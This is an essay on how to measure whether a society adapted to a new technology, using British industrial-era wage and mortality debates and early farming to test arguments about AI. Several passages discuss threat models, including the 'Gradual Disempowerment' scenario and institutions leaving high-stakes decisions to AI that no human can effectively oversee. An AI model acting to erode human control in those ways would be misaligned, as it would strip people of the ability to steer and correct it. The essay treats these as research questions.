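# How to measure whether a society has adapted successfully to a new technology

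## What it means to say that a society adapted

When a technology such as the steam engine spreads through a country, people change trades, firms reorganise and governments write new laws. These changes are usually called adaptation. A transition is the period in which a society takes up a technology that changes most of its economy or its institutions. Farming, printing, steam power and electricity are the standard examples of such technologies, and many people expect AI to be another.

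People argue from history that societies will probably adapt to AI, because earlier societies adapted to disruptive technologies and AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter. Most of the dispute is about the resemblance. The claim that earlier societies adapted gets less attention, perhaps because it sounds like plain history. But saying that a society adapted is a judgment, and it depends on the criterion used. A country that grows richer while most of its people lose their say in government may have adapted if the criterion is income, but not if it is political power. The argument also fails if people use one criterion for the past and another for the future. Evidence that electricity raised incomes supports a forecast that AI will raise incomes, but supporting a forecast that people will stay in charge would take a good deal of further work.

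### What people count when they make the argument

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, argues in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* that the great technologies of the last two hundred years did not bring widespread job losses, societal instability or diminished human worth. It also argues that general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy, profoundly improved people's lives, and that the balance was "overwhelmingly positive" even after counting pollution, traffic and climate change. This implies that a society has adapted successfully if it avoids disaster and is better off overall. ITIF expects evolving rules and practices to keep AI's risks manageable too.

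This claim depends heavily on what counts as "widespread" and "instability". The same two centuries include the revolutions of 1848 and two world wars. ITIF would have to hold either that industrial technology did not cause these or that the gains outweigh them. Both positions are arguable, but the historical record alone is not enough to establish either.

The Roots of Progress' *Do we get better or worse at adapting to change?* replies to Alvin Toffler, who coined "future shock" for the disorientation caused by too much change. It tentatively concludes that societies have become better at adapting, even relative to the pace of change, and supports this with historical comparisons. Bronze Age kingdoms collapsed in the 12th century BC, and nothing on that scale has happened since the Dark Ages. The potato blight of the 1840s cost Ireland a quarter of its population through death and emigration,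 and according to the essay, probably no modern event has done the same to a developed country. White phosphorus, which rotted the jaws of match workers, was introduced in matches in 1830 and was not widely banned until 1912. Radium paint, which did similar damage, was used from about 1914 until 1970 at the latest.

The outcome being compared changes from the survival of a civilisation to population lost, and then to years until a ban. The essay acknowledges that the author thought of these examples offhand and that confirmation bias may have shaped the list. The larger problem is that none of these outcomes measures what worried Toffler. He predicted that people would become disoriented and less able to deal rationally with their surroundings, which could happen even if deaths fell for a century.

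Some writers judge adaptation by economic results. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), an article for the IMF's magazine, compares the productivity gains from computers and communications with those from early steam power. The recent gains came faster and were larger, and Kishtainy concludes that society has become better at harnessing the economic potential of new technologies. The article also reports Friedrich Engels's charge that machines and the factory system blighted workers' lives. Productivity figures would not measure such harm.

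The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imply a different outcome, in which people still have work and still have control over AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* argued for treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they restate the case in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that individuals, firms and governments can intervene at many points in between. They do not think adapting will be easy. In a set of slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that work has been almost totally redefined before, in the Industrial Revolution. He predicts that most future tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, and he wants governments to protect the foundations of democracy.

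Whether people keep control is a more interesting test than income, but the Industrial Revolution is a weaker precedent for it. It is good evidence that the content of work can change almost completely. It is little guide to keeping control of machines that make decisions, since people disputed who controlled the factory but nobody doubted that a person controlled the loom. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that they ask the wrong question and that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, a disagreement that employment figures alone could not settle.

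### Four choices behind the verdict

The outcome variable is the quantity used to judge whether a society adapted. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring resilience to advanced AI, sensibly puts defining the outcome before designing measurements. The verdict also depends on a horizon, a baseline and a threshold. The horizon is the date, or the number of years after the technology arrives, at which the outcome is measured. The baseline is either the state of things before the technology or an estimate of what would have happened without it. The threshold is the level that counts as success.

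For a quantity such as wages, "the society adapted" means that Y(T) / B(T) is at least k, where Y(T) is the outcome at horizon T, B(T) is the baseline at that date, and k is the threshold. With k = 1, success means doing no worse than the baseline.

In a hypothetical country, a new machine arrives in year 0. The table shows the average wage, adjusted for inflation and with year 0 set to 100, and two different guesses at how wages would have grown without the machine.

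| Years after arrival | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual wage | 100 | 92 | 95 | 115 | 150 | 210 |
| No machine, growth of 0.2% a year | 100 | 104 | 108 | 113 | 117 | 122 |
| No machine, growth of 0.8% a year | 100 | 117 | 138 | 161 | 189 | 222 |

Suppose the baseline is the wage before the machine and the threshold k is 1, so a country has failed if its wage is below the baseline. If the ratio of the wage to the baseline is 0.95 after 40 years and 2.1 after 100, the country has failed at the first date and succeeded at the second, even when everyone agrees on the figures. Someone who started work at fifteen in year 0 would be fifty-five at the first date and almost certainly dead by the second, so other people earn the higher wages. Historians have long argued over a partly similar real case, British wages during industrialisation.

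The verdict also depends on the other choices. If the threshold is lowered to 0.9, the country passes at year 40. If k stays at 1 but the comparison uses the faster of the two guesses, the country fails at year 100, since 210 / 222 is again about 0.95. Measuring the outcome at a single date also leaves out how wages moved before then. At year 60 the wage is 15 per cent above where it began. But if wages moved in straight lines between the dates in the table, they averaged about 98 over those sixty years, and a workforce of constant size earned less in total than it would have at the old wage.

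The time horizon also complicates real comparisons. The Roots of Progress compares the printing press, which helped to amplify the conflict behind more than a century of religious war, with the internet, whose damage so far looks smaller. It notes that the internet is only about thirty years old. Printing also looked fairly harmless after thirty years, since Gutenberg was printing by the 1450s and Luther's challenge to the Church came in 1517.

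The baseline is the only one of the four choices that historical records cannot settle, because nobody observes the same country without the technology. The threshold is the easiest to manipulate, especially for someone who picks it after seeing the results. The verdict also depends on whose outcome is measured. Most of the statistics are reported by country, so a country is the natural unit, but a country can meet the threshold while one of its trades or colonies does not.

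### Less harm, better lives, or the ability to choose

Choosing what to measure is hard because people use "adapted" to mean different things. They may mean that a society reduced the harm a technology did, or that its people ended up better off even after counting the harm. They may also mean that the society kept the ability to steer the technology and change course if it disliked the result.

Research on AI policy mostly uses the harm-reducing sense. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking as fixed what it can do and how far it has spread. The paper describes harm as the result of a chain of events: a developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Restricting the technology affects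 the first two steps, while adaptation affects the rest. If criminals use AI to write deceptive emails, a company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to spot the emails (defence), or plant false documents among its secrets so that a successful theft does less damage (remedy).

Bernardi and colleagues take their historical examples from Britain, where pedestrian road collisions and the number of smokers both rose and then fell. Speed limits and safety campaigns helped to bring down pedestrian deaths. The paper's baseline for judging such a fall is unusual because it holds the technology and its spread fixed. The comparison is with the same cars and no speed limits, not with a country without cars. Suppose a technology would kill 1,000 people a year if nobody responded, and speed limits or their equivalent cut that to 600. The society has adapted in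 this sense, even though the technology still kills 600 people a year. Falling casualties therefore can't show whether the technology was worth having, which is the question ITIF answers with its "overwhelmingly positive" balance. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation in general includes seizing benefits, and say they have chosen to study the downsides.

People can also be better off and yet have less choice. In a footnote, Bernardi and colleagues imagine people who lose their jobs to AI and receive compensation above their old pay, which leaves them better off, at least financially. That is a success by a welfare test. But these people can no longer strike, and they have nothing else to withhold if their payment is threatened. Whether they still have any choice depends on who sets the payment and whether they can influence that decision, neither of which can be inferred from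 the size of the payment.

A society needs the ability to choose in order to repair the other harms on the list, which is a reason to measure that ability separately. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies risks, finds responses, carries them out and checks whether they worked. A society that can no longer choose cannot run this cycle. They do include a case of this loss among their harms, in which institutions rely on AI because it seems cheaper or better, until AI alone takes high-stakes decisions that no human can effectively oversee.

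### The same problem in climate research

Climate researchers have had longer to think about adaptation, which they define as adjusting to a changing climate, for example by building flood defences, rather than cutting emissions. Adger, Arnell and Tompkins (2005) argue in *Successful adaptation to climate change across scales* that meeting its own objectives is not enough to make an action successful. Air conditioning cools the household that installs it, but its energy use adds emissions. A flood embankment protects one town but often increases the flood hazard downstream.

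Adger and colleagues therefore judge adaptation by four criteria. Effectiveness is the capacity of an action to achieve its stated aims. Efficiency is the balance of benefits against costs, including those with no market price. Equity concerns who gains, who loses and who decides. Legitimacy is the extent to which the people affected accept the decisions, whether or not they took part in them. Success on one criterion can mean abandoning another, and Adger and colleagues do not offer a formula for combining them. They argue that the weights emerge from societal processes of consent and action, and change over time. These changes make long transitions difficult to judge, because people who judge a transition after a century grew up in the society it produced and may have learned to value what it gave them.

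Adaptation to climate change has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide used to measure emissions cuts. Without one, governments adopted 59 indicators of progress at the COP30 climate conference in Belém in November 2025. Panama, Uruguay and several other countries protested that the final list erased two years of technical work, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). Months later, OECD's *What was agreed in Belém and why does it matter?* (2026) still found it unclear whether the indicators were mainly for measuring progress or also for guiding action and supporting access to finance. Governments adopted a further decision on the adaptation goal in Antalya in November 2026. It was one of a batch of decisions whose outcomes are described as weak in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee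 and Kung, 2026).

Narrower tests are possible. *Operationalizing and measuring climate change adaptation success* (2025) takes one prominent definition, under which an adaptation succeeds if it reduces risk and vulnerability without compromising sustainability, and tests it with data from 209 coral reef tourism businesses. A test on that scale falls far short of showing whether a whole country has adapted. A more radical approach is to give up on a universal measure of success and assess what people are able to do, based on whether they have the schooling, health care, information and decent government to pursue the futures they value. Someone still has to choose which abilities count, but this approach shifts attention from past outcomes to whether people can still influence what happens.

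### Five candidate measures

Five outcome variables cover most of what people mean when they say that a society coped with a technology. Output growth measures how much more a country produces, usually per person. Life expectancy measures how long its people live, and reflects some harm that income figures miss. Political inclusion is how far a country's adults have an effective say in how they are governed. Institutional survival is whether bodies such as parliaments, courts and churches still do their work after the transition. Retained human control is people's ability to steer the economy, the state and culture towards what they want, and to reverse course.

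The choice among them also affects which societies look like successes. *No True Scotland*, an essay on which historical cases should inform thinking about technology, compares several ways of picking out the civilisations that count. Picking those that served their people's welfare leaves out oppressive states with important technologies. Picking those that endured introduces survivorship bias, because failures leave fewer traces. Picking those that led towards the Industrial Revolution treats all the others as dead ends.

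The measures may also diverge in the future, even if they mostly moved together in the past. Output is often a surrogate measure, an easily observed quantity that stands in for the one that matters and is valid only while the two remain linked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how that link could break. As AI replaces human work and judgement, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden takeover. The paper considers the argument from past adaptation, framed as a question about "aggregate human welfare", and replies that welfare held up because economies and states needed people to take part. In the milder version of its scenario, people keep substantial wealth and the economy grows strongly while human influence over it shrinks, so anyone judging by output would conclude that society had adapted successfully.

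## Output growth and wages

Real output per head is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, adjusted for price changes and divided by its population. People who say that societies coped with past technologies usually have something like this measure in mind, and there is some reason to use it. In the early nineteenth century, the vast majority of humanity lived in what now counts as extreme poverty. Less than a tenth does today, and economic growth is the main cause, according to an essay published by the Hoover Institution. Historians can also estimate output. According to *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*, an Econlib encyclopedia article by the economist Clark Nardinelli, economic historians would rather measure happiness but use income because they cannot measure happiness.

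Britain between about 1760 and 1900 is the most debated case because it industrialised first. Its income per person, in 1970 US dollars, rose from $399 in 1760 to $427 in 1800, $498 in 1830 and $804 in 1860. In earlier centuries, periods of falling income had cancelled out the rises, so doubling income in a hundred years looks like a success.

Output per head is an incomplete measure, though. It is an average, so it can rise while most people gain nothing. It also rises when everyone works longer hours, even if nobody produces more per hour. It mostly excludes unpaid work, so a household that switches from baking bread to buying it adds to measured output without eating any better. Nor does it account for disease, a serious omission for cities that were growing richer and more crowded at the same time.

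Wages come closer to what happened to ordinary people. The real wage is the money wage divided by an index of prices, so it measures what a wage can buy. The labour share is the part of national income paid to people for their work. If w is the average money wage, L the number of workers, Y real output and p its price, then

labour share = wL / pY = (w/p) / (Y/L).

The right-hand side is the real wage divided by output per worker. If both grow at the same rate, workers keep the same share of a larger total. If output per worker grows faster than the real wage, their share falls.

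### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that British manufacturers were growing rich while their workers were not. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) concluded that Engels was largely right about the preceding decades but wrong about what would follow. Allen took output from estimates by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, and wages from Charles Feinstein's index of manual workers' earnings. The table sets both to 100 in 1780 and applies the growth Allen reports for each of the next two sixty-year periods.

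| | 1780 | 1840 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 100 | 146 | 277 |
| Real wage | 100 | 112 | 250 |
| Real wage relative to output per worker | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

Before 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the real wage by 12 per cent. After 1840, the real wage rose by 123 per cent, more than the 90 per cent rise in output per worker. The worst period was 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year and the real wage did not grow.

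These figures are rougher than they look. Allen had output estimates for only five years between 1760 and 1860 and interpolated the rest. He calculated profits by subtracting wages and land rents from national income, so any error in wages causes an opposite error in profits. By this method, he estimated that labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, while capital's share rose from 20 per cent to over 40.

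Allen attributes the pause to rising profits. The new machines raised the demand for capital, and so did the growth of towns, because each new job needed housing and streets as well as equipment. Firms could rarely save on capital by using more labour, or on labour by using more capital. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how readily firms swap them when their relative prices change, at about 0.2. An elasticity of zero would mean that production needed them in fixed proportions. So when productivity growth sped up after 1800, capital was scarce relative to what the new methods required, and its owners earned higher returns. The profit rate rose from near 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth.

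Workers on average saved nothing, so property owners had to fund any increase in capital. Allen estimates that capitalists saved about 20 per cent of their profits and landowners about 14 per cent of their rents. At those rates, moving £10 of every £100 of national income from wages to profits raises investment by about £2. Investment did rise, from about 6 per cent of output in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s and 1840s. This investment, paid for by the high profits, ended the pause. By mid-century the capital stock had caught up with the technology, and wages began to grow in line with output per worker.

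Allen fitted this model to the shares of labour, capital and land in only two years, 1770 and 1860. It still reproduced the timing of the changes in between, which counts in its favour. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on imported grain. The model tracks wages without these factors, so they aren't needed for the explanation, though they may still have had an effect.

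### Whose prices?

Crafts, one of the people whose output figures Allen had used, came to disagree with him. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), a working paper published in a journal in 2022, Crafts argues that labour's share of national income changed little. The disagreement is partly arithmetic, because Crafts recalculates the growth of output per worker between 1780 and 1840 by Allen's method and gets 39 per cent instead of 46. The larger disagreement is about which prices to use.

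Dividing the money wage by the cost of food, rent, fuel and clothing gives the consumption wage, which shows what workers can afford. Dividing it by the price of what the economy produces gives the product wage, which shows what labour costs employers relative to what they sell. The formula for the labour share requires the product wage, because p is the price of output. Allen used living costs because he did not have the annual index of output prices that Crafts could use a decade later.

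Suppose that output per worker and the product wage both rise by 40 per cent. Labour's share stays the same, because 1.40 / 1.40 = 1. If the prices of what workers buy rise 20 per cent more than the prices of what they make, the consumption wage rises by only about 17 per cent, because 1.40 / 1.20 = 1.17. A historian who uses the consumption wage to calculate labour's share gets 1.17 / 1.40 = 0.83 and wrongly concludes that the share has fallen by a sixth.

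Crafts's figures for 1770 to 1840 show the same pattern, but less starkly. Output per worker rose by 43.9 per cent, the product wage by 39.8 per cent and the consumption wage by 27.1 per cent. This implies that living costs rose about 10 per cent more than output prices, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between what workers produced and what they could buy. That part did not necessarily go to British capitalists, because the prices of cotton cloth and other exports were falling fast and some of the benefit went to foreign customers. Britain's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, fell from an index of 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840.

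Allen had anticipated the objection and also calculated labour's share from money wages and money income, which requires no price index. He still found a fall, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But he used old estimates of national income. Using newer ones, Crafts finds that labour's share rose from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 59.2 per cent in 1840. Crafts also cites later work by Allen, based on tables from the period showing how many families belonged to each class and what they earned, which puts the share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. Crafts probably has the better case on this point. Profits did rise from 17.2 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent.

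None of this made workers better off. Crafts uses Allen's own series for the consumption wage, which rises 27 per cent over seventy years, or about a third of one per cent a year. The product wage is the right measure of whether capitalists took the workers' share, but the consumption wage is needed to judge whether workers' lives improved, and Crafts and Allen differ little on that.

### More people, lower wages

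If capitalists did not take the gains, something else has to explain why wages grew so slowly. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, point to population. In its simplest form their model of wages is

W = (1 − α) A (Z/L)^α,

where W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land and L is the number of workers. The exponent α measures how strongly crowding on the land pushes wages down. With α at 0.5, doubling the workforce cuts the wage by 29 per cent, and productivity has to rise by 41 per cent to make up for it.

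They estimate α at 0.54 for the period before industrialisation, using the Black Death, which killed so many people so quickly that the change in wages can be attributed to the loss of workers. England's population then grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, while productivity rose by only about 2 per cent a decade before 1800 and 5 per cent a decade after 1810. Coal eventually helped, because steam engines replaced energy from pasture and woodland. Land then mattered less to production, and α fell to 0.29 by 1860.

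This is closer to Allen's view than it sounds. When he ran his own model without population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared, because there were fewer new workers to house and equip. He still thought population was only part of the explanation, since it grew just as fast after 1860 and wages rose anyway. The declining importance of land might explain that. However, the two accounts disagree about dates. Bouscasse and colleagues use the economic historian Gregory Clark's series of building workers' wages, which stagnate during the eighteenth century and rise sharply after 1800, just when wages in Allen's series stop growing.

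Population also affects the baseline. Crafts estimates that in the pre-industrial economy, population growth like that of 1770 to 1820 would have cut real wages by about 25 per cent. Against that baseline, the actual rise of about 12 per cent was a good result. But the comparison assumes that the population would have grown as much without industry, which is doubtful. When Bouscasse and colleagues let the number of working days vary in their model, they find that income can explain most of the population growth after 1740. To the extent that industry raised those incomes, the extra people and their effect on wages were part of the transition, so a baseline without the transition should exclude them.

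### Counting the wages and the working days

Even the basic wage figures are disputed. For 1780 to 1840, Crafts reports a rise of 12 per cent on Feinstein's index, 18 per cent on Allen's revision of it and 46.5 per cent on Clark's. Output per worker rose by about 38 per cent on the newer estimates, so wages grew faster than output per worker on Clark's index but much more slowly on the other two. Allen argues that some of the changes in Clark's price index make it worse than Feinstein's, and that even Clark's wages show a pause in growth, though a weaker one.

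Prices also explain much of an older version of this dispute, which Koot (2012) summarises in *The Standard of Living debate and Britain's industrial revolution*. In 1983 the optimists Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson found that the real wages of manual workers roughly doubled between 1781 and 1851, with most of the gain after 1820. Feinstein, a pessimist, found a rise of about 30 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Lindert and Williamson estimated that living costs fell by 51 per cent from the wartime peak of 1810–14 to 1849–51, while Feinstein estimated a fall of 37 per cent. With identical money wages, that difference alone would make Lindert and Williamson's real wage in 1849–51 about 29 per cent higher than Feinstein's. Much of the difference between the indices comes from how much weight each gives to particular goods and whether it includes potatoes, milk and beer.

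Feinstein then lowered his figure because each worker was supporting more dependants (3.06 on average in 1821, against 2.61 in 1771), cities were unpleasant to live in, and poor relief had become less generous. After these corrections, the typical working-class family in the United Kingdom was only 10 to 15 per cent better off in the 1850s than in the 1780s.

All these estimates also depend on how many days people worked. Most historians have multiplied daily wage rates by an assumed 250 days. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) instead uses 6,800 payments to workers hired by the year, plus an estimate for the board and lodging many of them received. Annual incomes measured this way follow GDP per head much more closely than the old series, and by Crafts's calculation they rose by 35 per cent between 1780 and 1840.

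That is weaker support for the optimists if workers earned the money by working more days. Dividing yearly pay by the daily rate gives the number of days a day labourer had to work to earn as much as a man hired by the year. That number rose from under 150 in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Humphries and Weisdorf therefore think that workers probably achieved their gains by working longer years. Someone who goes from 250 days to 300 at the same daily wage has 20 per cent more income and fifty fewer days off, but only the income appears in the statistics. Whether people chose the extra work or had it forced on them remains an open question.

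### The verdict in 1840 and in 1900

By Allen's figures, Britain in 1840 narrowly passes a test of whether wages had risen since 1780, but clearly fails a test of whether they had kept up with output. By 1900, wages were two and a half times their 1780 level and had nearly kept up with output. The IMF magazine's article on new technologies also describes the record as bleaker decade by decade than over centuries.

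Optimists rightly reply that the long-run gain is beyond dispute. According to Econlib, average income doubled between 1760 and 1860, so the poorest 65 per cent would have been worse off only if their share of income had halved. Their share fell from about 29 per cent to about 25, which left their average income more than 70 per cent higher. Even Feinstein, a pessimist, found substantial gains from the late 1850s. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that living standards grew slowly at best before 1820 and rapidly after 1840.

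The same arithmetic gives a different answer for a shorter period. Average income grew by about 0.3 per cent a year between 1790 and 1840, or 16 per cent in all. If the whole fall in the poorer two thirds' share, from 29 to 25 per cent, happened in those fifty years, their average income hardly changed (1.16 × 25/29 ≈ 1). Most economic historians think inequality rose in that period, though they disagree about how much.

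In *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), Robert Atkinson, who writes for ITIF, uses this history to reassure readers about AI. He cites Crafts's finding on the labour share against the claim that workers waited half a century for the benefits. But when output barely grows, workers with a stable share of it still wait a long time for substantial gains. Atkinson's stronger point is that early steam engines had few uses, so there was little new output for workers or owners to capture. By Crafts's estimates, steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 points a year between 1850 and 1870, almost a century after James Watt's patent.

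If productivity grew slowly, national figures for the period cannot show what happens to wages when a labour-saving technology spreads fast, which weakens the precedent both as a reassurance and as a warning. The evidence has to come from the few trades where such a technology did spread fast. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* examines hand spinning, which employed about 8 per cent of the British population around 1770, nearly all of them women and children. Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830, and machines wiped out the hand trade. By 1851, less than 1 per cent of the population worked in the factory jobs that the machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

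No national unemployment statistics exist for these years, so Schneider relies on local reports. In a survey for the Poor Law commission of 1834, 34 per cent of the 1,563 parishes that replied had little or irregular work for women, and 14 per cent had none. An average wage leaves out women with no work, because it covers only people who are still earning. Schneider notes that the episode is atypical in both the size of the trade and the speed of the change. Those features make it more worth studying for anyone who expects AI to be adopted quickly and widely.

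The same machines affected handloom weavers differently. Cheap yarn raised demand for their work, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. After the power loom arrived, their pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830. Anyone judging the technology by weavers' wages in 1805 would have thought it a great success.

Growth shows that a country can afford to compensate people like these, but not that it has done so. In Britain, relief payments fell by about 40 per cent after Parliament reformed the Poor Law in 1834, while output per worker was growing faster than it had for decades. The Financial Times column *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* adds that Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state, and that these were arguably responses to industrialisation. A rich country with all three might share its gains sooner,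 but output figures alone can't show whether it does.

Output and wage figures also cannot show whether growth will keep raising wages. In Allen's account, workers eventually benefited because the new capital needed workers to use it (an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.2). If capital can easily replace labour (an elasticity above 1), the same accumulation lowers labour's share of income instead of restoring it. Output per head rises in either case.

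## Life expectancy and bodily health

Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years that newborns would live if, at every age, they faced the death rates of a single period. It reflects some harms that wages do not, such as infections among people who took better-paid jobs in crowded towns.

To compute it, a demographer divides the deaths at each age by the number of people of that age and turns each rate into the chance of dying before the next birthday. The demographer then applies those chances in turn to an imaginary group of newborns and adds up the years they live:

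e₀ = (L₀ + L₁ + L₂ + …) / l₀,

where l₀ is the number of births and Lₓ is the total number of years the group lives between age x and age x + 1.

Life expectancy for a given year assumes that a child will face that year's death rates throughout life. But a girl born in Liverpool in 1841 faced the death rates of 1841 only as a baby, and at thirty she faced those of 1871. One bad year can also distort the figure. Deaths in 1841 alone give Liverpool a life expectancy of 25.7 years, while *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020) gives 27, based on deaths from 1838 to 1844.

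Infant deaths dominate early life expectancy figures because each one removes nearly a whole lifetime from the total. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 babies die in their first year, after 0.3 of a year on average, and the rest live to an average age of 50. Life expectancy is then (200 × 0.3 + 800 × 50) / 1,000, or about 40 years. If only 100 babies die, it rises to about 45, even though those who survive infancy still live to 50 on average. A life expectancy of 40 therefore doesn't mean that adults usually died at 40. In mid-eighteenth-century London, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday, compared with about 180 in England as a whole.

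Most past societies kept no register of deaths, so researchers also use adult height. Children who eat badly or keep falling ill grow less, and some never catch up, so an adult's height is a rough record of conditions some twenty years earlier. *The Standard of Living Debate in International Perspective* (Engerman 1997) describes how George Hakewill, who disputed the belief that mankind was decaying, proposed in 1630 to compare people's size over time using armour, beds, doors and dug-up bones.

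### Early farmers

Farming fed far more people than hunting and gathering had, but skeletons from many regions suggest that early farmers were shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them, by around 10 cm in some studies of western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean. The philosopher David Hume would have taken the larger population as a good sign, since he expected population to be largest, other things being equal, where people were happiest and best governed.

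Much of that gap could be genetic. Genetic differences explain about 80 per cent of the variation in height within many modern populations, and farming arrived in Europe partly with migrants. In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of genes from those of childhood conditions. They assembled bone measurements and ancient DNA for 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. For each person they calculated a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with height in living Europeans. They then compared each person's actual height with the height predicted from their score and sex.

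Relative to this prediction, the early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than the people who lived before farming. If the two groups did not differ, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Heights then recovered gradually through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages.

The result is fragile. Only 23 of the 167 people lived before farming, and the polygenic score explains only about 8 per cent of the variation in height. When Marciniak and colleagues added broader measures of ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm, which chance could more easily produce (P = 0.12), and the gap between early farmers and later people almost vanished. They regard this as an overcorrection, because ancestry and the score partly measure the same thing, but they still advise caution. Cox and colleagues compared over 1,000 skeletons with a similar number of DNA samples, mostly from different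 people, and found little change in actual or predicted height when farming arrived. In contrast, *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports a sharp fall in predicted height, which would make farmers shorter without any decline in health.

Early farmers in Europe probably grew up in worse health, but the evidence supports a loss of a few centimetres in height at most. The usual explanations are a narrower diet, failed harvests and the diseases of settled life. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* offers another possible explanation for the central Mediterranean, where women may have had children at shorter intervals and put energy into reproduction that would otherwise have gone into growth. This would explain both the larger population and the smaller bodies.

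Different health measures can also give conflicting results. Marciniak and colleagues looked for marks of childhood stress on skulls and teeth and found at least one on 14 of 18 early farmers, but also on 12 of 13 people from the Bronze Age, when heights had already recovered. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and describe a gradual recovery lasting 6,000 years. That is too long a period for judging whether a society coped, because it disregards the people who lived before the recovery was complete.

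### British industrial towns

Pamuk and van Zanden report in *Standards of living* that output per head in the United Kingdom rose by 87 per cent between 1820 and 1870, while life expectancy went from 40 years to 41. This period included the later part of Engels' pause in wages, but life expectancy stayed flat long after wages had begun to rise.

The national average conceals large differences between places. Maw's *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* puts life expectancy around 1840 at 45 years in rural Surrey and 25 in Manchester. In 1998 the historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argued that conditions in the large towns had got worse. They estimated that life expectancy in towns of more than 100,000 people fell to 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, recovered somewhat in the 1850s, and did not improve steadily until the 1870s.

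Davenport disputes the fall in life expectancy. The estimate for the 1830s is based entirely on burial records from Glasgow, and the one for the 1840s on life tables for only Liverpool and Manchester. The Liverpool table covers only 1841, and the Manchester table leaves out the healthier rural edges of the district, which the figures for later decades include. The next table shows life expectancy for the same central districts throughout. Davenport calculated the first row, and the other rows are Szreter and Mooney's figures.

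| | Birmingham | Bristol | Liverpool | Manchester | Average of seven large towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1838–44 | 36 | 33 | 27 | 28 | 33 |
| 1851–60 | 35 | 35 | 27 | 30 | 33 |
| 1861–70 | 35 | 36 | 25 | 29 | 33 |
| 1871–80 | 37 | 37 | 28 | 32 | 35 |
| 1881–90 | 39 | 39 | 29 | 35 | 37 |
| 1891–1900 | 38 | 43 | 30 | 36 | 39 |

By these figures, life expectancy in the towns stayed low for thirty years, with no special crisis in the 1840s. The trend before 1838 is harder to establish because no comparable figures exist for the large English towns.

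Davenport finds that more children aged one to four died from the 1830s onwards, but in the countryside as well as in towns. In the remote Devon parish of Morchard Bishop, 48 of every 1,000 children who reached their first birthday died before their fifth in 1825–37. In the surrounding districts, the figure for 1838–44 was 86. Davenport attributes much of the rise to a more dangerous strain of scarlet fever, which also struck Scandinavia and the United States.

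Szreter and Mooney (2020), in *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends*, reply that scarlet fever came too late, with no significant recorded effect until the 1840s and its deadliest period starting in the 1850s, at least a decade after the turning points in urban mortality. Davenport's own figures give this objection some support. Scarlet fever caused about 7 per cent of deaths at ages one to four in a sample of Manchester burials from 1830–44, so even if it had killed nobody before, it would have raised deaths at that age by only about 8 per cent. In a rejoinder, *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*, Davenport still argues that there is no robust evidence of a major fall in urban life expectancy. Davenport probably has the better case on the size of the fall, and Szreter and Mooney on the timing of scarlet fever.

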